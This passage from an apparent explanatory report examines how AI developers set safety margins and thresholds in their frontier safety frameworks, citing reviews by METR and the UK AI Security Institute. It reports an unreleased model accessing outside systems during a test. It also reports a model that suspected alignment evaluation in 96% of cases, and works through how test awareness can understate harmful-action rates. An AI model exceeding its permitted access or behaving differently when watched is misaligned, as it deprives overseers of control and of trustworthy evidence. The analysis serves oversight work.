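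Version 3 of the policy relies much more on argument. The blogger Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, describes it as a plan that Anthropic can change at any time, so outsiders mainly have to trust the company. Under this version, Anthropic publishes a report on its overall risks every three to six months. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, states its main claims in words rather than numbers. For example, it rates strong hidden capabilities as "unlikely" and severe misalignment that is both unknown and pervasive as "very unlikely". One reader might take "very unlikely" to mean 5% and another 0.1%.

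OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, sets out the company's current rules for meeting European and Californian law. It calls for "appropriate safety margins" without giving a number, and leaves the final decision to a "holistic judgment" of all the evidence. But it describes two cautious practices. OpenAI treats the result of a one-time capability test as a lower bound, because better tools and prompting may later draw out more. It has also treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence that they had.

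On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, an unreleased model. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches the "High" threshold needs safeguards before release, while one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. Eleven days later, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI still described the evidence about Astra as preliminary.

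By then OpenAI had paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that new monitoring would add about 20% to the computing power used by the work it monitored. GPT-6.1 Astra wasn't the only reason for these measures, since another unreleased model had accessed outside systems during a test. Still, a company that waited for firm evidence could have kept training for longer. OpenAI has since added safety cases, which are structured arguments that a model is safe enough for a particular use. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) gives Astra as an example of a model the company held back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

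Google DeepMind creates a safety margin by setting alert thresholds low enough to warn that a model could reach a critical level of capability before the next round of tests. These thresholds are part of its Frontier Safety Framework. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) lists version 3.0 of the framework, from September 2025. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for developers with less advanced models, similarly includes "pre-hazard" thresholds as well as thresholds for hazardous capabilities.

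METR notes that in 2025 the developers of Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think all took a precautionary approach to biological risk. Each concluded that its model might have reached the relevant threshold and added safeguards without waiting for proof.

### How uncertain are the assessments?

Anthropic's August report concluded that misalignment in its models, meaning that they pursue aims their developers did not intend, posed a low risk of catastrophic harm. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), who work at METR, examined this conclusion in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They thought it was probably right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and they put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment"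 and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

If risk is low mainly because models can't yet do enough damage, the margin shrinks with each more capable model, even if the safeguards stay as good. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Still, examples that Anthropic left out of the public version led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

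METR had much more access for its next review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covered the risk that AI models could speed up AI research. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Even with extensive private data, METR could not firmly establish whether they had.

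Developers can also change the threshold from which a margin is measured. Anthropic's August report includes updated thresholds for automated AI research and for biological and chemical weapons. Anyone comparing margins between two reports therefore has to check whether the model changed, the threshold changed, or both.

A model's awareness of being tested is another source of error. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, an Anthropic model from November 2026. According to UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), in 96% of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. This makes good behaviour in the test weaker evidence about behaviour in use, though it doesn't show that the model behaved better because it suspected a test.

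Suppose a model takes a harmful action in 1% of cases when it doesn't suspect a test and in 0.1% of cases when it does. If it suspects a test 96% of the time, the measured rate will be

0.96 × 0.1% + 0.04 × 1% = 0.136%.

If the model rarely suspects a test in ordinary use, the true rate is close to 1%, about seven times the measured rate. Running more tests of the same kind would make the estimate more precise but wouldn't correct this error. The evaluator could look separately at the 4% of cases in which the model showed no suspicion, but these are few and may differ from the rest in other ways. The model might also suspect a test without revealing it.

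Monitoring after release could catch some of what the tests miss, but it is also getting harder. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

### Should the margin be a fixed number?

The main argument for a fixed margin is that a company can't quietly reduce it after seeing an inconvenient result. Delaying a release is expensive, and a company that chooses its allowances after the test can usually find a reasonable-sounding argument for smaller ones. In the example above, cutting the allowance for under-elicitation from 10 points to 5 would clear the model. A regulator can also check a number and compare it across companies more easily than a long argument. NASA's minimum safety factors are an example of fixed margins.

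Those who prefer judgement to a fixed margin can reply that NASA's factors rest on long experience with structures whose loads and materials engineers understand, while AI developers have no comparable record. METR warns in its template that benchmark scores have no clear relationship to real-world ability to cause harm, so a 15-point gap could be large on one test and trivial on another. A fixed margin might also encourage companies to choose tests on which their models score poorly.

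A company that uses judgement, acting whenever it "cannot rule out" a dangerous capability, still has to decide how low the probability must be to rule it out. The model in the example, with a 28% chance of reaching the threshold, would fail under almost any reading of that rule, but companies could reasonably disagree about a model with a 3% chance. The rule also becomes less useful as models improve. Once every new model does well on the available tests, the company can't rule out the capability in any of them, and the threshold no longer separates more dangerous models from less dangerous ones.

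A reasonable compromise would be to set minimum allowances for the errors that companies can measure, publish them before testing, and allow judgement to raise them but not lower them. The Code is already a step towards this, since it lists the historical accuracy of similar assessments as something to consider when setting a margin. Suppose later testing had raised the scores of a company's last five models by 3, 4, 6, 7 and 11 points. An allowance of 5 points would have been too small for three of them. An allowance of 11 would have covered all five, but for the model that scored 35% it would leave less than 4 points for progress before the next test. Even 11 points might not be enough for the next model, especially if it is better at recognising tests.
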